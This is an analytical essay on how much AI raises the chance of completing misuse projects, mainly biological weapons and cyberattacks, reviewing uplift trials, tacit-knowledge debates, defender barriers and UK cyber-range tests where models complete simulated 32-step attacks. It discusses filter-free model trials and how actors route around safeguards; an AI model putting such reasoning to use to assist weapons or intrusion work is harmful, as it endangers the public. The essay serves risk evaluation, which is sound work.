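The actor's overall uplift always lies between the uplift on the route they would have taken without AI and the uplift on the route they switch to. They can still take the old route, so they do at least as well as AI allows there. The new route was no better than the old one before AI, so measuring from its starting point can overstate the gain but not understate it. The same reasoning applies to uplift on old and new tasks, and uplift on a route that looked hopeless before AI can be overstated in the same way as uplift on a Cadillac task.

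Changing routes produces another sudden gain.

| Chance on route B with AI | Uplift measured on route B | True uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5-fold | None |
| 1.0% | 10-fold | None |
| 1.7% | 17-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 5.0% | 50-fold | 5-fold |

AI can improve route B tenfold without changing the actor's prospects at all. From then on, every further improvement counts in full.

The right comparison depends on the actor. Someone who lacks the contacts or equipment for route A never had that route's 1% chance, so the 17-fold figure is correct for them. If half of all actors are in that position, the average chance rises from 0.55% to 1.7%, or about threefold. For an actor with the resources to try both routes independently, the chance rises from 1.1% to 2.7%, or 2.4-fold.

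All this assumes that actors choose well. If AI raised route B only to 0.5% but made it look easy, an actor who switched to it would halve their chance of success. Most people never attempt such a project, but misplaced confidence can lead some of them to try. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) warns that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may try it, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds.

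### Whether some bottlenecks stay put

Freed time, chains and new routes get the actor past a hard step only if it can be passed at all. Tacit knowledge is the usual candidate for a bottleneck that doesn't move. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest case for it in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that written instructions leave out much of what their writers know, and that people have to adapt even good instructions to their own equipment, supplies and skills.

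Her main evidence comes from a Soviet weapons plant that received samples and extensive protocols from the institute that had designed the product, but still needed five years to make it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and fitting the process to local conditions took three years of further experiments. Because this was a state programme with trained staff, it is good evidence that documents alone can be far from enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it doesn't show how much of what the designers passed on could have been explained in a conversation.

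Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper published by RAND, argue that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, explains their reasoning. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody has done so. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why something failed, and argue that AI can give guidance on each.

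One of Brent and McKelvey's examples is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself a demanding multi-stage process from online sources. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to work around practical constraints and repeatedly find out what had gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory test case and judged the models' guidance accurate.

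The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill without a teacher. But it is a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up rarely leave a record. The amateur also succeeded without a modern chatbot. If such cases are common, the barrier is lower for everyone than experts assume, which raises the baseline and the risk but not necessarily the uplift from AI. The dialogues with the AI models are more direct evidence about uplift, but they test whether the advice is right, not whether a novice could carry it out.

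Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds that such arguments define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that nobody has yet written down. Some is personal skill that people may not know they have. Some belongs to a team, with no member holding all of it, and tends to be lost when the team splits up. Some lies in how an organisation works, and secret programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning because they have to avoid detection. She adds that even experts, who are better placed than novices to judge AI's guidance, have to test it in practice.

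Part of the disagreement is about what "communal" knowledge means. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* had already divided tacit knowledge into "somatic" knowledge, such as muscle memory, "weak" knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't, and "communal" knowledge, which draws on many fields. It predicted that AI would lower the weak and communal barriers and leave the somatic one largely in place. But it uses "communal" for knowledge that a well-read adviser could supply, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses it for knowledge that exists only in a team that has worked together, so both could be right about the kind of knowledge they describe.

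A current barrier can also be temporary. Olvera interviewed biosecurity experts for *Tacit Knowledge* and concluded that practical skill still limits people who work without a mentor. But even the most sceptical of them expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make such expertise easier to transfer. At present, experts have to recalibrate automated equipment for each new process, and an actor who outsources one part of a project still has to do the rest. A commenter with laboratory experience objected that the essay exaggerated how much skill routine work requires.

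Under the product formula, the chance of finishing depends heavily on whether the hardest step can be improved. Suppose one of the four hard steps in the ten-step project has a 1% chance of success that neither AI nor extra time can change. AI takes over six steps, with an 80% chance of success on each, and the freed time raises the chance on each of the other three hard steps to 87.5%. The chance of finishing rises from 0.002% to 0.18%, a 90-fold relative uplift, but it can never exceed 1%, however much the other steps improve. If advice and practice could raise the hardest step's chance to 20%, the chance of finishing would be 3.5%.

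Neither side discusses practice much. Even if AI can't teach a physical skill, it can free up time to practise it. How much that helps probably depends on feedback. Olvera describes laboratory skill as something people learn by failing repeatedly while someone experienced watches, and a person who fails alone may not find out why. On the evidence so far, it seems safer to treat tacit knowledge as a barrier of uncertain height that AI partly lowers than as one that is fixed or imaginary.

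### Barriers that defenders add

Defenders can also create a bottleneck by adding a barrier that every actor has to get past. If a fraction d of them do, the barrier multiplies everyone's chance of finishing by d. AI's relative uplift stays the same, but its absolute uplift shrinks. In the ten-step project, where AI raised the chance from 0.1% to 1.6%, a barrier that stops 94% of attempts brings the AI-assisted chance back to 0.1%. Defenders can offset the time AI saves by imposing a delay. AI cut the project from 100 days to 77.5, so a compulsory 22.5-day wait that AI can't shorten restores the original length.

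This works only if the actor can't go around the barrier. Suppose a barrier lets through one attempt in ten, and defenders can put it on either of the two routes from the earlier example.

| Where the barrier is | Route A | Route B with AI | The actor's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Route A only | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Route B only | 1% | 0.17% | 1% |
| Both routes | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

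Defending route A, which actors used before AI, achieves nothing. Defending route B removes the uplift from AI, but strengthening that defense further would add no protection, because the actor has already gone back to route A. Only a barrier on a step that both routes share lowers the chance of success below the original 1%.

Safeguards on AI systems work like a barrier on route B. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have released some recent models with stronger filters because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Even a perfect filter would only return the actor to their baseline without AI help, while a barrier on a shared physical step could take them below it.

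A barrier also becomes less effective if AI helps people get past it. If AI raises the chance of getting through from 10% to 50%, the barrier cuts the risk from unaided actors tenfold but the risk from AI users only twofold, so AI's uplift on the whole project is five times as large as without the barrier. Time that AI saves on other steps can have a similar effect. If extra hours count as extra tries, 2.5 times the effort raises a 10% chance of success to 23%. An actor who can try ten times, with no penalty for failing, gets through 65% of the time. But if each failed try carries a 50% risk of ending the project, the chance of getting through is at most 18%, however many times the actor is willing to try. Retrying therefore helps much less against a barrier that exposes people who fail than against one that only turns them away.

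Some measures work by making other steps harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force secret programmes to buy from scattered sources. The parts may not fit together, so the programme has to do more experiments, which expose gaps in its knowledge. She also recommends inspections, even if they never catch anyone, because past programmes that feared a visit stopped work, moved equipment and sometimes destroyed documents and stock.

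Destroying finished work pushes a project from the repeat model towards the restart model, which lowers the chance of finishing most for unreliable actors. In the earlier example with a 5% monthly hazard, having to restart after every failure lowered that chance by 38 percentage points for the actor without AI, but by only 14 for the actor with AI.

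## What controlled trials have found

In a controlled trial, researchers measure uplift by giving AI to some people and comparing them with similar people who have only the internet. This method doesn't require assumptions about how the steps of a project combine, unlike the calculations above. But most misuse trials stop at a written plan or a set of answers, so they can't show whether better steps lead to more finished projects. One large laboratory trial followed people through several tasks and found signs of progress on many steps, but no increase in the number of people who finished.

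### Plans on paper

The first trials with an internet-only group are now mainly of historical interest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 teams plan an imaginary attack, some with AI models from summer 2023 and the rest with only the internet. Expert ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

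Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. In its trial, novices who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on their plans as novices who had only the internet. Such trials were small. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

The 2.53 is also a ratio of scores, not success chances. When every step must work, a plan that gets most things right can still have almost no chance of succeeding. In a trial Anthropic described earlier in 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

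Amazon has since run a much larger trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports on 527 people, most of them with a little relevant coursework, who wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only the internet, and another had AI from the start. A third group wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. Experts scored each plan four to six times without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

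Raters judged between 19% and 69% of the AI's instruction to be at least expert level, depending on the kind of weapon. Yet the AI produced what Amazon calls "material uplift" for only one of the four kinds. Expert-level advice alone is therefore a poor sign of uplift, perhaps because people with a search engine can find enough of the same information.

To meet Amazon's definition of material uplift, AI has to improve at least one rating by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the rating's scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. A gain at a single stage can meet this test, but the test is much harder to meet for the project as a whole. The experts' average estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted plan would lead to a delivered weapon ranged from 7% to 23%, taking the lowest average for each kind of weapon. Near the bottom of that range, AI could double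 the estimated chance from 4% to 8% without reaching the required ten percentage points.

The effect also depended on when people got help. For at least one kind of weapon, AI had significant but opposite effects on new plans and revised plans. A trial that gave people AI only at the start, or only for revision, would have found only one of these effects.

A more recent trial used a different baseline, an existing AI model. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared ten novices who used its new model, Beam, with ten who used Kimi K3. This was a reasonable baseline for Reflection's question, which was how much risk Beam would add to what was already available. But Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and the trial cannot support that because both groups might have done much better than people with only the internet. One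 outlier also had a large effect on the averages.

None of these plans was carried out, so nobody can check the experts' estimates of success against actual results.

### Questions answered on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave 57 novices sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through many questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had science and programming experience, and each usually did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet.

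Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the underlying rates at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a gain of around twelve percentage points, and it means that novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. (Those two rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes some statistical adjustment.)

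On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had the internet but no AI. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

More surprisingly, the AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Some people must have rejected correct answers, asked poor questions or left out information the model needed. In those cases the novice limited the results, so uplift could rise without any improvement in the models if people learned to use them better.

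The problems were separate, so the trial measured only step uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts the trial's large effect with the much smaller ones found in laboratories and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems likely, though the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and time allowed.

### Tasks in a laboratory

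The first of two laboratory trials, *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., December 2025), compared ten novices with and without AI on a routine procedure. The AI users did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the AI sometimes slowed participants down. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect. If the participants were split into two groups of five, even four successes in one group and one in the other would not be significant.

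The trial by Hong and colleagues is the main evidence on whether gains on individual steps lead to gains on the whole project. Active Site ran the trial in summer 2025, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in how to use AI. Researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once. The staff who judged the results did not know who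 had used AI.

Five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Cell culture, an assembly task and a production task formed the core series of steps. The other two tasks tested a basic skill and a measurement technique. The numbers in the table of people who succeeded at each task were calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

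| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skill | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembly | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
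| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups may be less alike than they were when randomly assigned.

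Whole-task results don't show partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. A larger share of AI users than of other participants completed each step except the last one in the assembly task.

The 22 results are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. Someone who gets far into a task also counts as a success at every earlier step, so a small lead at the start can show up in many of the results. A better summary is the estimated probability that AI helped people get further in each task, which ranged from 81% to 96%. Those figures suggest a real benefit but don't prove one.

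The six days saved on cell culture are the difference between the two groups' average time without success, up to a limit of 53 days. That average was 39.3 days for the internet group and 33.3 for the AI group. Participants who never succeeded were counted as taking all 53 days, so the six days reflect both faster successes and more of them. On the same measure, AI users were 0.1 days slower over the whole core sequence, but about 94% of all participants never completed it, so the averages could differ very little.

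Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5% for a typical task and 77.8% for the core sequence.

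### Whether the gains multiplied

The trial did not find anything close to a 2.9-fold increase in the chance of completing all three tasks. That is roughly the increase we would expect if the tasks were independent and AI made each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed (1.42³ ≈ 2.9).

| Way of estimating the effect on the core sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Typical-task estimate, multiplied three times | 2.9 |
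| Measured ratios for the three core tasks, multiplied | 1.6 |
| Hong and colleagues' combined model | 1.32 |
| Ratio of people who actually finished | 0.79 |

The prediction of 2.9 is uncertain. The typical-task estimate behind it draws on tasks outside the core sequence, where AI users did slightly better, and its interval is wide. Cubing the lower end gives 0.4, and cubing the upper end gives 18. The ratios measured on the three core tasks are a better starting point, and their product is only 1.6 because AI users did worse on the assembly task.

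The trial's designers expected a larger effect. When they chose the number of participants, they assumed that AI would raise the chance of success from 53% to 58% on cell culture, from 58.5% to 85.5% on assembly and from 42% to 63% on production. If the tasks were independent, those gains would make completing all three 2.4 times as likely. But the designers also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at production, so they expected completion to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.15.

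Outside forecasters, who were biology experts and people with strong forecasting records, expected fewer people in both groups to finish but a similar ratio between the groups. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

### Why more people did not finish

Chance explains part of the gap. Five people finished in one group and four in the other, so two or three different outcomes would have reversed the result. If the true completion rate were 6.6% without AI and 1.6 times as high with it, the AI group would still have had no more finishers than the internet group about one time in five. If AI made completion 2.9 times as likely, this would have happened only about one time in a hundred. The result is therefore strong evidence against a 2.9-fold effect and weak evidence against a 1.6-fold one.

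Hong and colleagues similarly estimate that, because few people finished without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of completion, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

*Correlated skill* probably explains more. If success on each core task had been independent of success on the others, about one person in the internet group and one or two in the AI group would have completed all three. Instead, five and four people did. The trial's design caused some of this overlap, because people could attempt production only once they could keep cells alive. But even if everyone who succeeded at production had also succeeded at cell culture, only about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks if success at production and assembly had been independent.

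There is also direct evidence that ability carried over from one task to another. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, whichever group they were in. Previous biology experience made no clear difference.

When successes cluster like this, the overall gain is no longer the product of the gains on separate tasks. In the extreme case, everyone who succeeds at the hardest task also succeeds at the others, so the chance of finishing equals the chance of succeeding at the hardest task. If assistance made success at each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would then make completion only 1.42 times as likely.

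The counts suggest that the bottleneck also moved from production to assembly. In the internet group, production had the fewest successes of the three core tasks, with nine. In the AI group, production rose to 14 successes and assembly had the fewest, with 12. Five of the nine internet users who succeeded at production completed the whole sequence, compared with only four of the 14 AI users who did. More AI users succeeded at production, but most of them did not succeed at assembly. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they show how extra successes at one step can fail to produce more completed projects when the people who achieve them do not succeed at the other steps.

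Some participants may have failed to finish because they ran out of time. When the eight weeks ended, AI users had got further than the internet group at most steps, and a longer trial might have let more of them finish. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group, so AI users had more time left for production. But they were behind at the final step of the assembly task, where more time would help only if they could find out what they were doing wrong.

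### Wrong advice on one task

Wrong advice from the AI is the best-documented explanation for the results of the assembly task. People could do part of that task, choosing the right components and a suitable method, entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested components as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

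*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. Many participants had requested several components, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

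The success rate for the hands-on part therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper figure, since people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, because the models often gave wrong advice about a problem that required no manual skill.

If all 60 AI users had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the assembly task, instead of 12. A third of the AI users who succeeded at assembly completed the whole core sequence. If that share had stayed the same, eight would have finished, about 1.6 times the internet group's rate. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest. But it suggests that errors on a single computer-based step could have hidden a moderate uplift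 on the whole project.

Mistakes by AI users explain why they did no better than the internet group only if AI caused more mistakes than it prevented, or at least failed to prevent the ones people make anyway. People without AI may have chosen wrong components just as often.

Participants' opinions fit the view that AI was less useful than it looked. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while internet users became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Demonstrations may teach some practical skills better than written advice.

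Poor use of the models may also have mattered, though the evidence is mixed. In an assessment published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers suggests that many people may be slow to learn how to get the most out of AI. For example, 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret pictures of their experiments. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, though this may be because people who were struggling asked for more help.

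### What the trial rules out

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large increase in their chance of completing a project. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates has an upper limit of 2.62, or 2.35 in the combined model. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. These limits allow for both no effect and a doubling of the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to about 13%.

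The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task applies to step uplift, not to uplift on longer projects. If ten independent steps each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all ten would rise 33-fold. Real gains may not multiply this much, because some of the same people succeeded at different tasks in this trial, but three core tasks are too few to establish what would happen over ten.

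The core sequence also fell slightly short of an end-to-end measurement. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and had participants do them as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. A real project would include steps that the trial left out. The absolute uplift would be smaller if AI did not help with those steps, but if it did help, the trial would have missed part of AI's effect.

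Other features of the trial could have made AI look more or less useful than it would be elsewhere. Switching off the safety filters gave participants fuller answers than they would get from most public models. But they could use AI only during their sessions, and they had none of the specialised tools that people can build around a model. According to METR, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

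The age of the models is the most serious limitation. Four new leading models came out during the trial, although participants could use some of them before it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle badly written questions much better. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial today could produce a different result, even with equally inexperienced people. If correlated skill was the larger part, better models would raise completion less than their gains on separate tasks suggest.

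Most experts and forecasters had expected more people to finish and AI to help more. According to METR's assessment, several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after people saw the result and one another's predictions.

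### Skilled people

Both laboratory trials studied novices. According to the product formula, people who already succeed at most steps can gain more than novices in absolute terms, even when their relative uplift is smaller. The evidence on these more skilled people comes almost entirely from written work.

OpenAI's 2024 trial compares experts and students most directly, because both groups used the same model on the same tasks. Experts' accuracy scores rose more than three times as much as students', and their completeness scores rose twice as much (0.82 points versus 0.41). None of these results was statistically significant, and the model is long out of date.

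Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. In 2025, biologists with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written laboratory problem with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists at the same level raised their average score from 0.37 to 0.64 out of 1. This 1.73-fold gain was statistically significant, but the reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

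These ratios are lower than the 2.53 for novices with Claude Opus 4, as the formula predicts for people with a higher baseline. But the trials used different models and tasks, so the comparison shows little about who gains more.

AI can mislead experts who are working outside their own field. In *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of something outside their field. Those with AI did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant, and the models' false statements misled some of them. People who knew that field better might have noticed the errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge but, as Esvelt's result illustrates, those gaps are also where they are least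 able to check its answers.

No published trial appears to have measured what AI adds to experienced people's success in a laboratory. In its assessment, METR calls for such studies to begin soon but expects them to be considerably harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and when they attempt something new, no established procedure exists to score them against.

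## What software work and cyberattacks show about whole projects

Only nine people completed the core sequence in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which is too few to measure how help with some steps affects completion. Software work and cyberattacks provide larger samples, because programmers regularly publish finished work and leave a record of the earlier stages, and researchers can run the same simulated attack many times.

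### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted an AI tool 21 to 30 weeks before with similar developers from a year earlier. Programmers save a group of related changes as a *commit*, submit commits for colleagues to review as a *pull request*, and publish a *release*, a numbered version for others to use.

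| Weekly output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits whole files under the developer's supervision. Adding autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task, brings the cumulative gains to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

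Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and may have done so because they had a busy period ahead. But when developers adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, their commits settled only 23% higher, so a busy period or enthusiasm for a new tool probably doesn't explain most of the 109% increase.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains by modeling software work as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort, such as reviewing and testing. An elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between earlier output and human effort fits the autocomplete results best. At that value, and with the weight the model gives to earlier output, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Interactive agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, so they must help with more than writing code. The researchers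 also conclude this and think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over later stages.

A commentary with the same title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, instead fits Amdahl's law to these results. If commits measure the speed of the assisted work and releases measure the speed of the whole process, AI assists about 35% of the work, and releases could never rise by more than about 53%. The estimated share depends on using commits to measure the assisted work. It barely changes between generations of tools on that measure, which makes it look like a fixed feature of programming, but it is 13% for autocomplete and 19% for interactive agents when lines of code are used instead.

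Released software can still go unused. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are poor or people don't have the attention to find them, and the data are consistent with both.

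The number of new iPhone apps also grew much faster than releases per developer, possibly because AI let some people publish an app who would never have finished one before. These people are the closest software equivalent of novices attempting a harmful project, but the GitHub comparison would mostly exclude them because it tracks people who were already programming and leaves out tools aimed at non-programmers.

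### Why another estimate is so much higher

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure in a July 2026 note to estimate how much their research output had increased. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that people divide their time sensibly. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

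The estimate hardly changes with the elasticity. The first row of the table applies Kwa's formula to the value from the GitHub study, and the other rows are his own.

| Elasticity | Speed-up of coding needed for eightfold code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 270-fold | 1.5% | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
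| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

At an elasticity of zero, code output could not have risen eightfold. Researchers who spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, so they would need at most twice as much code. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding has sped up less than 23-fold and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher.

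The two elasticities measure different things. The 0.25 comes from autocomplete tools and describes how well extra code replaces human effort at the next stage when that effort is fixed. Kwa's figure comes from much more capable agents and describes how people divide their time between coding and everything else when they can shift it. The table shows that the elasticity isn't the main reason for the gap, because Kwa's method gives a 2.5-fold gain even at 0.25.

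The larger disagreement is about how much a line of code is worth. Interactive agents raised lines of code on GitHub 8.4-fold, very close to Anthropic's figure. Kwa's simplest formula predicts a 2.9-fold gain in output from that increase, but releases rose only 1.2-fold. The formula would give 1.2 if coding had taken only about 9% of developers' time, or if nearly six new lines were worth one old line. Alternatively, releases may be a poor measure of output, because a developer can put much more into each one without publishing more often.

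Kwa accepts that AI may write longer code for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83 and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code, Kwa lowers his estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. His colleague Nate Rush suspects that the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold, because people also write things they hardly need. If so, research output would rise about 1.6-fold by the simplest formula.

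Anthropic could settle much of this by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much its new code accomplishes per line. A count of finished research projects would help more, since neither lines of code nor releases measure research directly. Even a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up researchers would not show how much it speeds up the company's research as a whole, which also needs computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Greenblatt in which a 2.83-fold gain for researchers speeds up research and development only 1.77-fold. That is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

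### Review becomes the slow step

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the number had risen 2.09-fold. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46-fold, because some of the rise was a firm-wide trend.

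Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about twice its original level after nine months. A short trial would have captured only the initial increase. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company dealt with this mainly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

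*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a less uniform pattern in the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. The drop in review is clear among "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents at once. Other people reviewed under 30% of these operators' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024.

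The firm studied by He and colleagues fits the moving-bottleneck model better than Amdahl's law, because when human review slowed the work, the firm partly replaced it with AI review. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that an AI author makes. The firm was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects.

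### Simulated attacks from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out a complete cyberattack on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on one of its ranges, "The Last Ones". The model works alone, so the test measures the whole project except for gaining the first foothold.

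Tests of single skills are poor predictors of success at a whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average and completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. If each step had a 71.4% chance of success and the model got only one try at each, it would finish about once in 48,000 attempts. The attack's steps must therefore be easier than the expert tasks, or the model must recover from failures. Both are probably true, since a model can easily try again after a failed command on a simulated network.

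Some steps also seem much harder than others. If every step were equally likely to end the attempt, a model that finished two of ten attempts would complete about 16 steps on average. The Decoder reports an average of about 22 for the leading models, which suggests failures cluster at a few difficult steps late in the attack. Ten attempts are too few to be sure. If they do cluster there, a model that gets better at those few steps could go from rarely completing the attack to usually completing it.

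Success rates have since risen quickly. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These networks were small and had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

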